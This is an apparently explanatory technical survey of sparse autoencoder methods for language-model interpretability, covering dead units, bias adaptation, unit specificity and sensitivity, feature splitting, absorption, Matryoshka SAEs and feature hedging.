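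A stronger L1 penalty does not guarantee fewer active units. In one setting of Plascencia's experiment, raising the penalty weight λ from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the share of active units from 30 to 48 percent, but the activations shrank enough that their sum still fell.

Later designs avoid shrinkage by not penalising how strongly units activate. *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024) explains that a Gated SAE applies the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that decides whether a unit fires. JumpReLU SAEs usually penalise the number of active units, and TopK SAEs need no penalty.

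### Dead units

A unit stops learning if its pre-activation falls below zero on every input. Its template, direction and bias no longer change, and only a change in the shared baseline b_d could bring it back. Researchers call such a unit dead. The L1 penalty can push units into this state, because when a unit fires on an input that other units already reconstruct, the update lowers its pre-activation. Bricken and colleagues found that high learning rates, small batches, repetitive data and long training runs affected the number of dead units.

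In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), between 61 and 83 percent of the units in standard SAEs for the language model Qwen3-8B were dead, depending on the layer, when training included no remedy. More units die when fewer are allowed to be active at once. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, TopK SAEs with 9,216 units trained on Gemini text embeddings had an average of 374 dead units with k = 256 and 2,713 with k = 64.

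Bricken and colleagues revived dead units by resampling them. At four points in training, they looked for units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They gave each one the direction of an input that the SAE reconstructed badly, choosing inputs with probability proportional to the square of their loss. The unit's template pointed the same way but was a fifth as long as the average live unit's, and its bias was zero, so at first it fired weakly and only on similar inputs. Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more interpretable units, though it also caused spikes in the loss.

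A more common remedy today is an auxiliary loss, which trains the inactive units to predict the residual that the active ones leave (*Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). It often works well. In the retrieval study, it cut the average number of dead units at k = 64 from 2,713 to 38, although the result varied widely across three runs.

If the auxiliary loss applies an ordinary ReLU to the inactive units, those with negative pre-activations still output zero and receive no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU with a leaky version that lets a small negative signal through, and a synthetic test confirmed that gradients then reach these units. Changing the sparsity penalty can also help. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty that rescaling the directions cannot reduce, and these SAEs needed no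 resampling.

Counting only dead units can understate the problem, because other units fire too rarely to be useful. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of units that fired on about one token in ten million, and almost none of them were interpretable. When Neel Nanda replicated their work on another one-layer model, he found no dead units, but more than half of the units fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare units had the same template, and 95 percent of them fired together on one input. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), BatchTopK SAEs with few active units had many nearly dead units despite an auxiliary loss, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

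### Setting each unit's firing rate directly

Chen and colleagues control each unit's firing rate directly, whereas a sparsity penalty or a limit on the number of active units controls it only indirectly. They also prove that a simplified version of their method recovers the right directions, and they believe this is the first such guarantee for an SAE training algorithm.

The data model is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which concept strengths are never negative and at most s of the N concepts are present in any input. The concepts' directions must be nearly at right angles to one another. Concepts must also rarely occur together, so that among inputs containing one concept, the fraction that also contain any other given concept is far below 1/√N.

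The co-occurrence limit is much stricter than the 80 percent in the two-concept calculation. For 256 concepts, the limit, 1/√N, is about 6 percent, and in simulations the share of concepts that the SAE recovered dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached it. The calculation compared two finished dictionaries, whereas the simulated SAEs had to find the directions from a random start.

The algorithm, called bias adaptation, takes the biases out of gradient descent. Each unit has a target firing rate, and training proceeds as follows.

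1. Scale every activation vector to length 1 and update the weights by gradient descent on the reconstruction error alone, with no sparsity penalty.
2. Every 50 steps, measure how often each unit has fired and the highest pre-activation it has reached.
3. If a unit has fired more often than its target, lower its bias by a fraction of its highest pre-activation, but never below −1.
4. If it has fired on fewer than one input in a million, raise its bias by a fraction of the average highest pre-activation in its group, but never above 0.

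Lowering a unit's bias makes it respond more selectively, while raising the bias keeps it from ceasing to activate altogether. No single target activation frequency suits both common and rare concepts, so the full method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the units into groups with different targets. The default is ten groups, with targets ranging from 10 percent down to 0.1 percent.

The theorem covers one group of units with a fixed negative bias, where each unit uses the same vector as its template and its direction. It assumes that the concept directions are random and that each unit's output is too small to affect the other units. It also requires three conditions to hold.

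- **Firing rate.** The target p must lie well above 1/N and well below both n/N and N^(−(1+c²)/2), where n is the number of entries in an activation vector and c depends on how the concept strengths are distributed. Roughly, a unit should fire more often than its concept occurs, but less often than the square root of that frequency.
- **Width.** The SAE needs at least about N(1/p)^(1/h²) units, where h is a strength that the concept reaches on a reasonable share of the inputs containing it.
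- **Balance.** No concept may be much rarer than the most common one, and none may be too weak.

Under these conditions, after a fixed number of training steps, every concept has at least one unit whose template points almost exactly in the concept's direction, with a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. The proof starts from the fact that, with enough random units, each concept has one that happens to match it unusually well and matches other concepts only weakly. That unit fires more often when its concept is present, so its updates contain more of that concept than of any other, and the match improves at each step.

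The width condition requires far too many units to explain ordinary training. For a simulation with 384 equally strong concepts, three present at a time and a 1 percent firing rate, it requires about 384 × 100³, or 384 million, units. Chen and colleagues used 1,024. They attribute the difference to an interaction between units that the theorem leaves out, in which units stop competing for a concept that another unit already represents.

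The balance condition also fits language models poorly. Bricken and colleagues' units typically fired on between one token in a thousand and one in a million, which suggests that concepts differ greatly in frequency. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, an SAE with a single target missed many of the concepts that occurred less than 30 percent as often as the others. With several groups, the SAE still found a good portion of these concepts when they occurred less than 10 percent as often.

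Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only the unit's direction, so the unit may still fire when the concept is absent. A unit that fires more often than its concept occurs must sometimes fire without it. If the concept is present on one input in 10,000 and the unit fires on one in 1,000, the concept can be present for at most a tenth of the unit's activations.

Chen and colleagues tested the full grouped method on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They trained SAEs with about 66,000 units on the MLP outputs of layers 2, 13 and 26, using 100 million tokens of GitHub code or Wikipedia text. With the same share of units active, the grouped method reconstructed the vectors about as well as TopK and better than either an L1 penalty or bias adaptation with one group. The results changed little with the number of groups or their targets, as long as there were at least ten groups and the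 highest target was large enough. Separate training runs also produced matching units more often than with TopK, though runs with the L1 penalty matched even more often in three of four comparisons.

None of these measures directly shows that a unit responds to one concept. The closest evidence is that some units had activations near a baseline on most tokens and far above it on a few, as we would expect if each detected a single concept. One of these units fired just before the word "class" in program code.

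### Selectivity over the course of training

If training steadily makes units more specialised, monosemanticity should rise throughout training. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, tracked it over 25 passes through the data, though in SAEs for models that process images, not for text-only language models. For each unit, they took pairs of images that activated it and measured how much the sets of units active for the two images overlapped. They also used an older score, which uses a separate model to measure how similar the images are.

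For DINOv3, a purely visual model, both scores generally rose early in training, then fell and levelled off, whereas for BLIP2, which handles images and text, the overlap score declined from the beginning. TopK SAEs with k = 10 had clearly higher overlap scores throughout training than those with k = 32 or 64, which fits the idea that a tighter limit on active units favours specialised units. Among BatchTopK SAEs, the number of active units made less difference.

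The overlap score can fall without units becoming less selective. If the same few units fire on every image early in training, any two images will have similar active sets, and the score will drop once the units begin to respond to different things. The older score does not depend on the active sets in this way, so its similar rise and fall for DINOv3 is better evidence that selectivity can peak before training ends.

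## What selectivity means and how it is measured

Filus and Pokuciński's overlap score compares the inputs that activate a unit with one another, so nobody has to name the unit's concept. Saying that a unit detects Arabic script is a stronger claim. To test it, researchers have to identify where Arabic script occurs and compare that with where the unit fires.

### Specificity and sensitivity

A unit can fire when its concept is absent or fail to fire when it is present. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, define a measure for each kind of error. Specificity is the probability that the concept is present given that the unit fires. Sensitivity is the probability that the unit fires given that the concept is present. These measures are also called precision and recall, respectively, and the F1 score combines them.

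Suppose a concept is present on 100 out of 100,000 tokens, and three units behave as follows.

| Unit | Tokens on which it fires | Of these, tokens with the concept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| B | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| C | 100 | 90 | 90% | 90% |

The concept is always present when unit A fires, but when A doesn't fire, the chance that the concept is present drops only from 0.1 to 0.08 percent. Unit B always fires when the concept is present, but the concept is absent in nine out of ten of its activations. Only unit C is selective by both measures.

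In medicine, specificity instead means the share of healthy people who test negative. By that definition, unit B would score 99.1 percent, because it is inactive on 99,000 of the 99,900 tokens without the concept. Almost any rarely active unit would score as well, so the medical definition is of little use for rare concepts.

Specificity also depends on how common the concept is in the text. If the concept were ten times as common and unit B's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, its specificity would rise from 10 to about 53 percent. A specificity figure is therefore hard to interpret without the concept's frequency.

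Researchers can calculate both measures exactly with artificial data because they have a list of the concepts in it, which nobody has for a language model. *SynthSAEBench* builds vectors with 768 entries from 16,384 known concepts, matches each unit to its closest concept and reports the unit's precision, recall and F1.

### What counts as one concept

Monosemanticity is a separate property, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines as the condition that different concepts do not share a unit. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use a similar condition for a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. For example, the Arabic-script unit fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so it responds to one concept if the concepts in the set are scripts and to at least three if they are languages.

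A monosemantic unit can have low sensitivity. Unit A in the table fires only on its concept but misses 80 percent of cases, which other units may cover. A unit with low specificity may also be monosemantic, because its label may be too narrow. A unit labelled "Golden Gate Bridge" that also fires on Alcatraz has low specificity for the bridge but might have high specificity for San Francisco landmarks.

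The choice of concepts matters less for the mixtures that first worried researchers, such as a unit that responds to both academic citations and Korean text, because no sensible list would treat those as a single concept. Bricken and colleagues put more effort into measuring specificity than sensitivity because a unit that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in this obvious way.

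### The Arabic-script unit

Arabic script made a good first test because a computer can recognise it from the characters alone. Bricken and colleagues gave each token a score that did not depend on the SAE:

score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ]

Here s is a string of text ending at the token. P(s | Arabic) is the probability of the string in Arabic-script text, and P(s) is its probability in the training data as a whole. The score is positive if the string is more typical of Arabic script than of text in general. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm simplifies to

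P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic)

The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if all the characters in s belong to Arabic Unicode blocks, the ranges of character codes reserved for the script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If P(Arabic) is 0.0013, the ratio is about 770 in the first case and less than one in ten million in the second, so the score is positive in the first and negative in the second. For tokens that are only fragments of a character, the researchers sampled occurrences of the token and measured how often it was part of an Arabic character. Since earlier tokens can also affect a unit, they used the highest score among all the strings ending at the token.

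DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary letters and digits, have no Unicode blocks of their own. Bricken and colleagues modelled them as random strings in which each DNA letter has a probability of 1/4 and each base64 character has a probability of 1/64.

Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of all tokens but 81 percent of those on which the unit fired, so the unit was more than 3,000 times as likely to fire on a token in Arabic script as on any other token. Its specificity rose with the strength of its activation, from 25 percent when it was barely active to 98 percent when its activation was above 5.

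Of the unit's weakest activations, 25 percent occurred on Arabic text. That is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the data, so a weak activation is evidence of Arabic, but poor evidence by itself. The activations on other text had a limited effect on the reconstruction, since most of the unit's total activation came from Arabic text. Some of them may not have been errors, because the score treats punctuation as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence.

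The unit also missed some Arabic. In a random sample of text, it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", which means "the", and a second Arabic unit fired in exactly those places. When a character took up two tokens, the unit fired only on the last one, while a third unit fired on the first. The sensitivity of a single unit can therefore understate how well the SAE as a whole detects a concept.

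Bricken and colleagues captured both kinds of error in one number, the correlation between a unit's activation and the sign of the score. They calculated it for the Arabic unit, using about 40 million tokens, and for three other units.

| Unit | Correlation with its score | A source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The score misses sequences that contain spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other units cover some Arabic tokens |
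| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another unit fires on the first token of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The score also picks up hexadecimal strings, which have their own unit |

A low correlation can thus result from a crude score as well as a poor unit. The researchers read examples where the DNA unit and its score disagreed, and the unit had correctly indicated DNA in all but two. The results show that highly selective units exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers picked these four units for having concepts that were easy to define.

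### Why the strongest examples mislead

Researchers often label a unit by reading the 20 or so examples that activate it most strongly. For the Arabic unit, a random sample of 20 examples with activations above 5 would be entirely Arabic about two-thirds of the time. In a sample of 20 examples that barely activate it, only about five would be Arabic. A reader who saw only the first sample could easily conclude that the unit fires only on Arabic.

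The bias is worse if a unit responds to two concepts at different strengths. Suppose a unit activates at about 10 on mentions of Socrates and about 4 on mentions of Los Angeles. Its 20 strongest examples will all be about Socrates, so it will look monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues report that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic for this reason. The strongest examples also provide no measure of sensitivity, because the unit fires on all of them.

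Testing the label on random text does not solve the problem. Zhang and Wang point out that if the two concepts together activate the unit on only 0.01 percent of tokens, a random sample will probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because it correctly predicts that the unit will be inactive on every token.

A better test samples from the whole range of activations. Bricken and colleagues divided each unit's range into 11 equal intervals. One of them rated examples from 412 intervals, drawn from 162 units and neurons, without knowing whether they came from a unit or a neuron. The ratings, out of 14, took into account how well the examples and the effects on the model's predictions fitted a single interpretation. The median was 12 for units and 0 for neurons. Even for units, strong activations fitted the interpretation better than weak ones.

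Zhang and Wang automated a similar test. They gave a language model a description of a unit and three examples, one each from its low, medium and high activations, and asked it to rank the examples by how strongly they activate the unit. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. To validate the test, they wrote a false description of each of 80 artificial units, swapping its medium and high activations. Their test scored the correct description higher for all 80 units, whereas tests based only on whether a unit fires did so for at most 22.

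They then applied the test to more than 600 SAEs. The model ranked the examples correctly 61.8 percent of the time for the quarter of units that contributed most to the total activation, and 64.1 percent of the time for the others. The gap is small, and it was not statistically significant for JumpReLU or Gated SAEs, but it fits Smith and colleagues' warning that an average over randomly chosen units can be misleading. In the median SAE, the ten units that fired most often, out of thousands, supplied 7.8 percent of the activation on an input.

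### Abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, Anthropic researchers extended SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models. They tested four units that seemed to detect the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. No set of characters identifies a passage about brain science, so they used another language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well the proposed concept fitted the text at about 1,000 activations for each unit.

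All the strong activations were rated as highly consistent with the concept, while weaker activations fitted less well, as with the Arabic unit. The Golden Gate Bridge unit fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit unit fired weakly on instructions about which holes to put mechanical parts through. Weak activations might mean the model is less certain, or that the text is related to the concept without being an example of it. They might also come from interference, a poorly learned direction or an inaccurate label, and the ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

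The researchers had again chosen units that were easy to interpret, but they also compared randomly chosen units with neurons. The random units were significantly more specific than the neurons, and explanations written by Claude 3 Opus predicted the units' activations better than the neurons'. The main gap in the evidence was sensitivity, for which the researchers had only a basic check. In that check, the Golden Gate Bridge unit was the most active unit on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language they tried.

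Two months later, Turner and colleagues measured sensitivity on ordinary text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how relevant each concept was to 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, on a scale from 0 to 10. The bridge appeared too rarely to study. The other three units did not fire on most snippets where their concept was present, even when the rating was very high. For example, the brain-science unit did not fire anywhere in a passage on nerve growth in the central nervous system that Claude had rated 10. The test was lenient, because a unit counted as detecting the concept if it fired on just one of the 128 tokens.

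Some other units responded to more of the relevant snippets but were often less specific. The one that responded to the most neuroscience snippets seemed to detect descriptions of experiments on human subjects, which may have nothing to do with the brain. The researchers also found units that responded to some of the missed snippets, such as one that fired near the word "brain", but they could not find combinations of interpretable units that accounted for every clear case.

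These results could mean that the brain-science unit detects brain science unreliably, or that it reliably detects something narrower that the researchers described too broadly. They cannot easily distinguish these possibilities with a test that starts from a label.

### Comparing activations on labelled text

A model doesn't need to judge each text in a dataset that people have already sorted into categories. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) uses five such datasets to compare SAE units with neurons, its term for the entries of the activation vector. The paper covers two language models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, but its main results are for Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 units.

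In one comparison, researchers listed the 80 units with the highest average activation for each category and measured how many units the lists shared. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38 percent for the entries of the activation vector and about 18 percent for the smaller SAE. This measure ignores differences in how strongly a listed unit responds to each category. A unit that is weakly active on nouns and strongly active on verbs may appear in both lists, even though its activation distinguishes the two.

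They therefore devised a concept separability score, which compares the whole distribution of a unit's activations across k categories. Let fᵢ be the distribution for category i, and let M be the average of the k distributions. The score for one unit is

D = √( [H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)] / log₂ k )

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the unit behaves identically in every category, M is no more spread out than each fᵢ, and D is 0. If the distributions do not overlap at all, D is 1. For an on-off unit that fires on 90 percent of texts in one category and 10 percent in another, D is 0.73. With 60 and 40 percent, it is 0.17.

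On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, the average score was 0.405 for the entries of the activation vector, 0.621 for the smaller SAE and 0.680 for the larger one. The order was the same on the other four datasets. The smallest improvement was on texts sorted by emotion, where the scores were 0.322, 0.431 and 0.446.

A unit can have a high separability score without responding to only one concept. If silence counts as an activation of zero, an on-off unit that fires on exactly seven of the 14 DBpedia classes scores 0.51 under the formula, while one that fires on only one class scores 0.31. Fereidouni and colleagues correct for this by giving a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to a single category. But that rule can also favour units that hardly ever fire, since a unit that fires on only one text fires in only one category. This could explain some of the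 advantage of SAEs, especially wider ones.

The comparison also favors the SAE if the entries come from the residual stream, where single entries may not mean anything. The score still has some practical value. Across the models and SAEs in the study, it correlated at 0.77 with how precisely the researchers could suppress one category without affecting the others, when they used methods that only partly reduce activations.

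### Measuring sensitivity without a label

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested units without first describing their concepts. For each unit, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activated it, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The unit's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description of the unit to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate it, apparently because the descriptions were often too general.

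The test depends on the new texts resembling the old ones. To check this, people compared 62 new texts that had not activated their units with real examples, without knowing which was which. They judged 79 percent of these texts indistinguishable from the unit's examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated it. In most of the failures, therefore, the unit did not respond to a text that resembled its examples.

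In an SAE with about a million units for Gemma 2 2B, most of the units tested had high sensitivity, but some with clear labels did not. Of 1,347 units that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

Sensitivity fell as SAEs became wider. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 units and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues tested. At a given width, SAEs with more active units per token had higher sensitivity.

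These averages exclude units with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and units that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened. These exclusions removed 51 percent of the units at the smaller width and 79 percent at the larger, so the results describe relatively common and simple units. Most of the excerpts were a unit's strongest examples, so the new texts probably resembled its clearest cases. Sensitivity to less typical cases could well be lower.

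In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether units that fire on a text still fire on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of k. For rare units, which they defined as those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497. Increasing the width from 3,072 to 12,288 units had almost no effect.

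The two studies measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Tian and colleagues on both width and the number of active units. Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, whereas Tian and colleagues looked for activations on individual tokens. Huang and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs were also far smaller than Tian and colleagues' million-unit SAEs. When Huang and colleagues quadrupled the width of SAEs for Gemma-2-9B to 65,536 units with k fixed at 64, the sensitivity of rare units fell, but only from 0.672 to 0.647. The evidence that very wide SAEs have less sensitive units therefore still stands, but the effect of the number of active units seems to depend on the type of SAE and the test.

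Some units stop firing on a paraphrase because they detect particular words that it replaces, which is not a fault. In TopK SAEs, however, whether a unit dropped out also depended heavily on how close it had been to the cut-off. Units that barely made the top k on the original text dropped out 94 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above the cut-off. In one case, a unit ranked 128th out of the 128 allowed fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the meaning. Training the SAE to keep such units above their closest competitors raised the sensitivity of rare units on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The same method did not help on Gemma-2-9B.

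## When sparsity produces misleading units

An SAE unit can miss cases of its concept, or mix several concepts together, even when training has gone well. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active units, and the dictionary that does this best does not always have the most selective units. Broad units can therefore split into narrow ones, general units can fail to fire on some cases of their concept, and one unit can merge several correlated concepts. Some units also fire on a large share of tokens, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fault.

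### Broad units split into narrow ones

One of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs had a single unit for base64 text. A larger SAE had three units instead, one that fired on letters, one on digits and one on base64 that encodes ASCII characters. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of splitting.

Splitting a broad unit into narrower ones lowers the loss because a narrow unit's direction can include details that the broad unit's direction leaves out. For example, the direction of a unit for digits in base64 can be the sum of the "base64" and "digit" directions. Without this unit, the SAE would need two active units or would fail to reconstruct the digit part.

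A larger SAE may also have units for concepts that the smaller one missed. To tell these apart from split units, Leask and colleagues inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the new unit adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE adds it twice.

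Researchers inserted each unit of a 1,536-unit SAE for GPT-2 Small into a 768-unit one. Units whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while more similar units tended to increase it. The researchers then added the dissimilar units and used the similar ones to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE. They moved in stages from 768 units to 12,288 this way, and both adding and swapping reduced the error on average. Adding units raised L0, the average number of units active per input, while swapping usually lowered it.

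*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the larger dictionary's units represented new concepts. The rest represented much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary's units, but with fewer units active.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a Gemma Scope SAE with one unit for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". Both are easy to recognise, and a researcher can combine them to detect either case. But splitting can leave the general concept without a unit. If a language model treats punctuation marks as one category, an SAE with separate units for commas, periods and question marks does not make this obvious.

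A large SAE can also combine independent concepts in a single unit. Suppose every input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. A small SAE can use six units, one for each shape and each colour, with two active on each input. An SAE with nine units can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active on each input. The larger SAE is sparser, but it has no unit for blue or for square.

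Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE broke the direction of an "Einstein" unit down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The direction is therefore not elementary, though the language model may still use Einstein as a concept in its own right.

One proposed remedy is to penalise directions that a second SAE can break down in this way. In *MetaSAEs* (2026), this penalty made units less likely to fire together at the same average L0 and raised their automated interpretability scores. A stronger penalty made units fire together even less often, but training the two SAEs jointly without the penalty had no consistent effect.

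### General units develop exceptions

In absorption, the general unit remains but fails to activate on some examples of its concept. This can arise when one concept (the child) occurs only with another (the parent). For example, the word "short" (the child) always starts with S (the parent).

Let P and C be the directions of the parent and the child, at right angles and of length 1, and let each concept have strength 1 when present. Rebuilding an input with both concepts takes a total activation of 2 with two dedicated units. It takes only 1.41 with a child unit whose direction is halfway between the two, (P + C)/√2, as long as the parent unit stays inactive. The following templates achieve this with all constants at zero.

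| Unit | Template | Direction | Activation on P alone | Activation on P + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | P − C | P | 1 | 0 |
| Child | √2 C | (P + C)/√2 | 0 | 1.41 |

The parent unit still adds only the parent's direction, but it no longer fires when the child is present. The child unit still fires only when the child is present, but its direction now includes the parent's. Absorption also reduces the number of active units from two to one, so TopK and L0 penalties favour it, as L1 penalties do.

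Chanin and colleagues reproduced this pattern in an SAE with four units, trained on artificial data with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, each unit learned one of them perfectly. When one concept occurred only if another was present, absorption affected just the units for those two concepts.

They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because the right answers are easy to check. They prompted the model for a word's first letter and recorded its activation vectors at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and found the SAE unit whose template best matched the probe. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs performed as well as the probes. Units in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to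 show the reverse.

In an SAE with about 16,000 units and an L0 of 59, the unit for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". A unit for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had an S component only about a fifth as large as the first unit's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

Setting this unit to zero affected the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other unit. The effect was no longer significant when the researchers first removed the S component from the unit's direction. The model's knowledge that "short" starts with S therefore passed through a unit that seemed to be about something else.

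To measure how often this happens, Chanin and colleagues looked at the words that the probe classified correctly. They counted a case of absorption when none of the SAE's main units for the letter fired and a single other unit, whose direction partly matched the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This count is probably too low, because it misses cases in which the effect is spread over several units or the main unit still fires weakly.

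Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including some for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 and in wider SAEs, which may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption the same way in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 40 and found a rate of 0.49.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. The units are arranged in nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the input without help from units outside it:

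loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m units alone. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used 65,536 units and set m to 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The early units take part in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general concepts, while later units can specialise.

The two-concept example shows why this discourages absorption. With an L1 weight of 0.2, absorption reduces an ordinary SAE's loss by about 0.11 on each input with both concepts. Suppose an inner group includes the parent unit but not the child unit. If the parent unit does not fire on such an input, the inner group cannot reconstruct any of the input, and the group's loss is 0.81 higher than if the parent unit had fired.

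At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. Splitting also decreased, from an average of three units per letter to one. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 units had a unit for female words, including the name "Lily". With 1,000 units, "Lily" had its own unit, and the unit for female words no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 units had units for individual names but also kept a general unit without such gaps.

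The nested groups made training about 50 percent longer and reduced the variance explained from 72 to 70 percent at an L0 of 40. A small loss is expected because absorption improves reconstruction at a given L0. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that Matryoshka training does not guarantee that the same general units will appear when the SAE is trained with a different L0.

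### Narrow dictionaries merge correlated concepts

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but causes hedging (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). If concept A has a unit and concept B does not, the SAE can often reduce its error by mixing some of B into A's unit.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 whenever A is present and 0 otherwise. The squared error is smallest when the baseline equals the average input without A, and the unit's direction equals the difference between the average inputs with and without A. If both concepts have strength 1, this difference is

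A + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] B

The unit is pure only if B is equally common with and without A. Chanin and colleagues trained single-unit SAEs on four versions of this problem, and the results agree with the formula.

| Relationship | P(B given A) | P(B given no A) | Predicted amount of B | B in the trained unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| B occurs only with A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About a quarter as much as A |
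| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive, but none with a strong L1 penalty |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

A strong L1 penalty helps only in the third case, where a template that includes some of B also makes the unit fire on inputs that contain B alone, which increases the penalty. In the second case, B never occurs alone, so including it causes no such extra firing. In the fourth, the template includes a negative amount of B, which does not make the unit fire more often.

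To detect hedging in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 units to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If an old unit's direction had included part of a concept that now had its own unit, the direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions had shifted along the new ones, compared with random directions. They used directions because absorption changes the parent unit's template but not its direction.

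Hedging was much more severe in SAEs with 4,096 units or fewer, but it still occurred at 65,536 units, the largest size tested. In one example, a new unit fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old unit whose direction changed most in response had detected "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to hedging because their inner groups are narrow dictionaries. Hedging adds some of the child concept to the parent unit's template, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two effects cancel by giving the inner groups less weight in the loss. In an artificial example with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 produced almost perfect units.

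For Gemma 2 2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one worked better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several measures, including splitting and the accuracy of classifiers that use only a few units. But a single set of weights cannot always balance the two effects for every unit.

### A lower L0 does not always make units more selective

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that allowing too few active units can make each one less selective. If L0 is lower than the number of concepts typically present, units start to mix concepts even when the dictionary is wide enough.

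One experiment used artificial data with 50 concepts, of which an average of 11 were present in each input. An SAE with an L0 of 11, meaning that 11 units were active on average, learned every concept correctly. With an L0 of 5, a correct dictionary has to leave out about six concepts on a typical input. A unit can recover some of what is missing, without increasing L0, if it also contains a little of the concepts that often occur with its own. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0.

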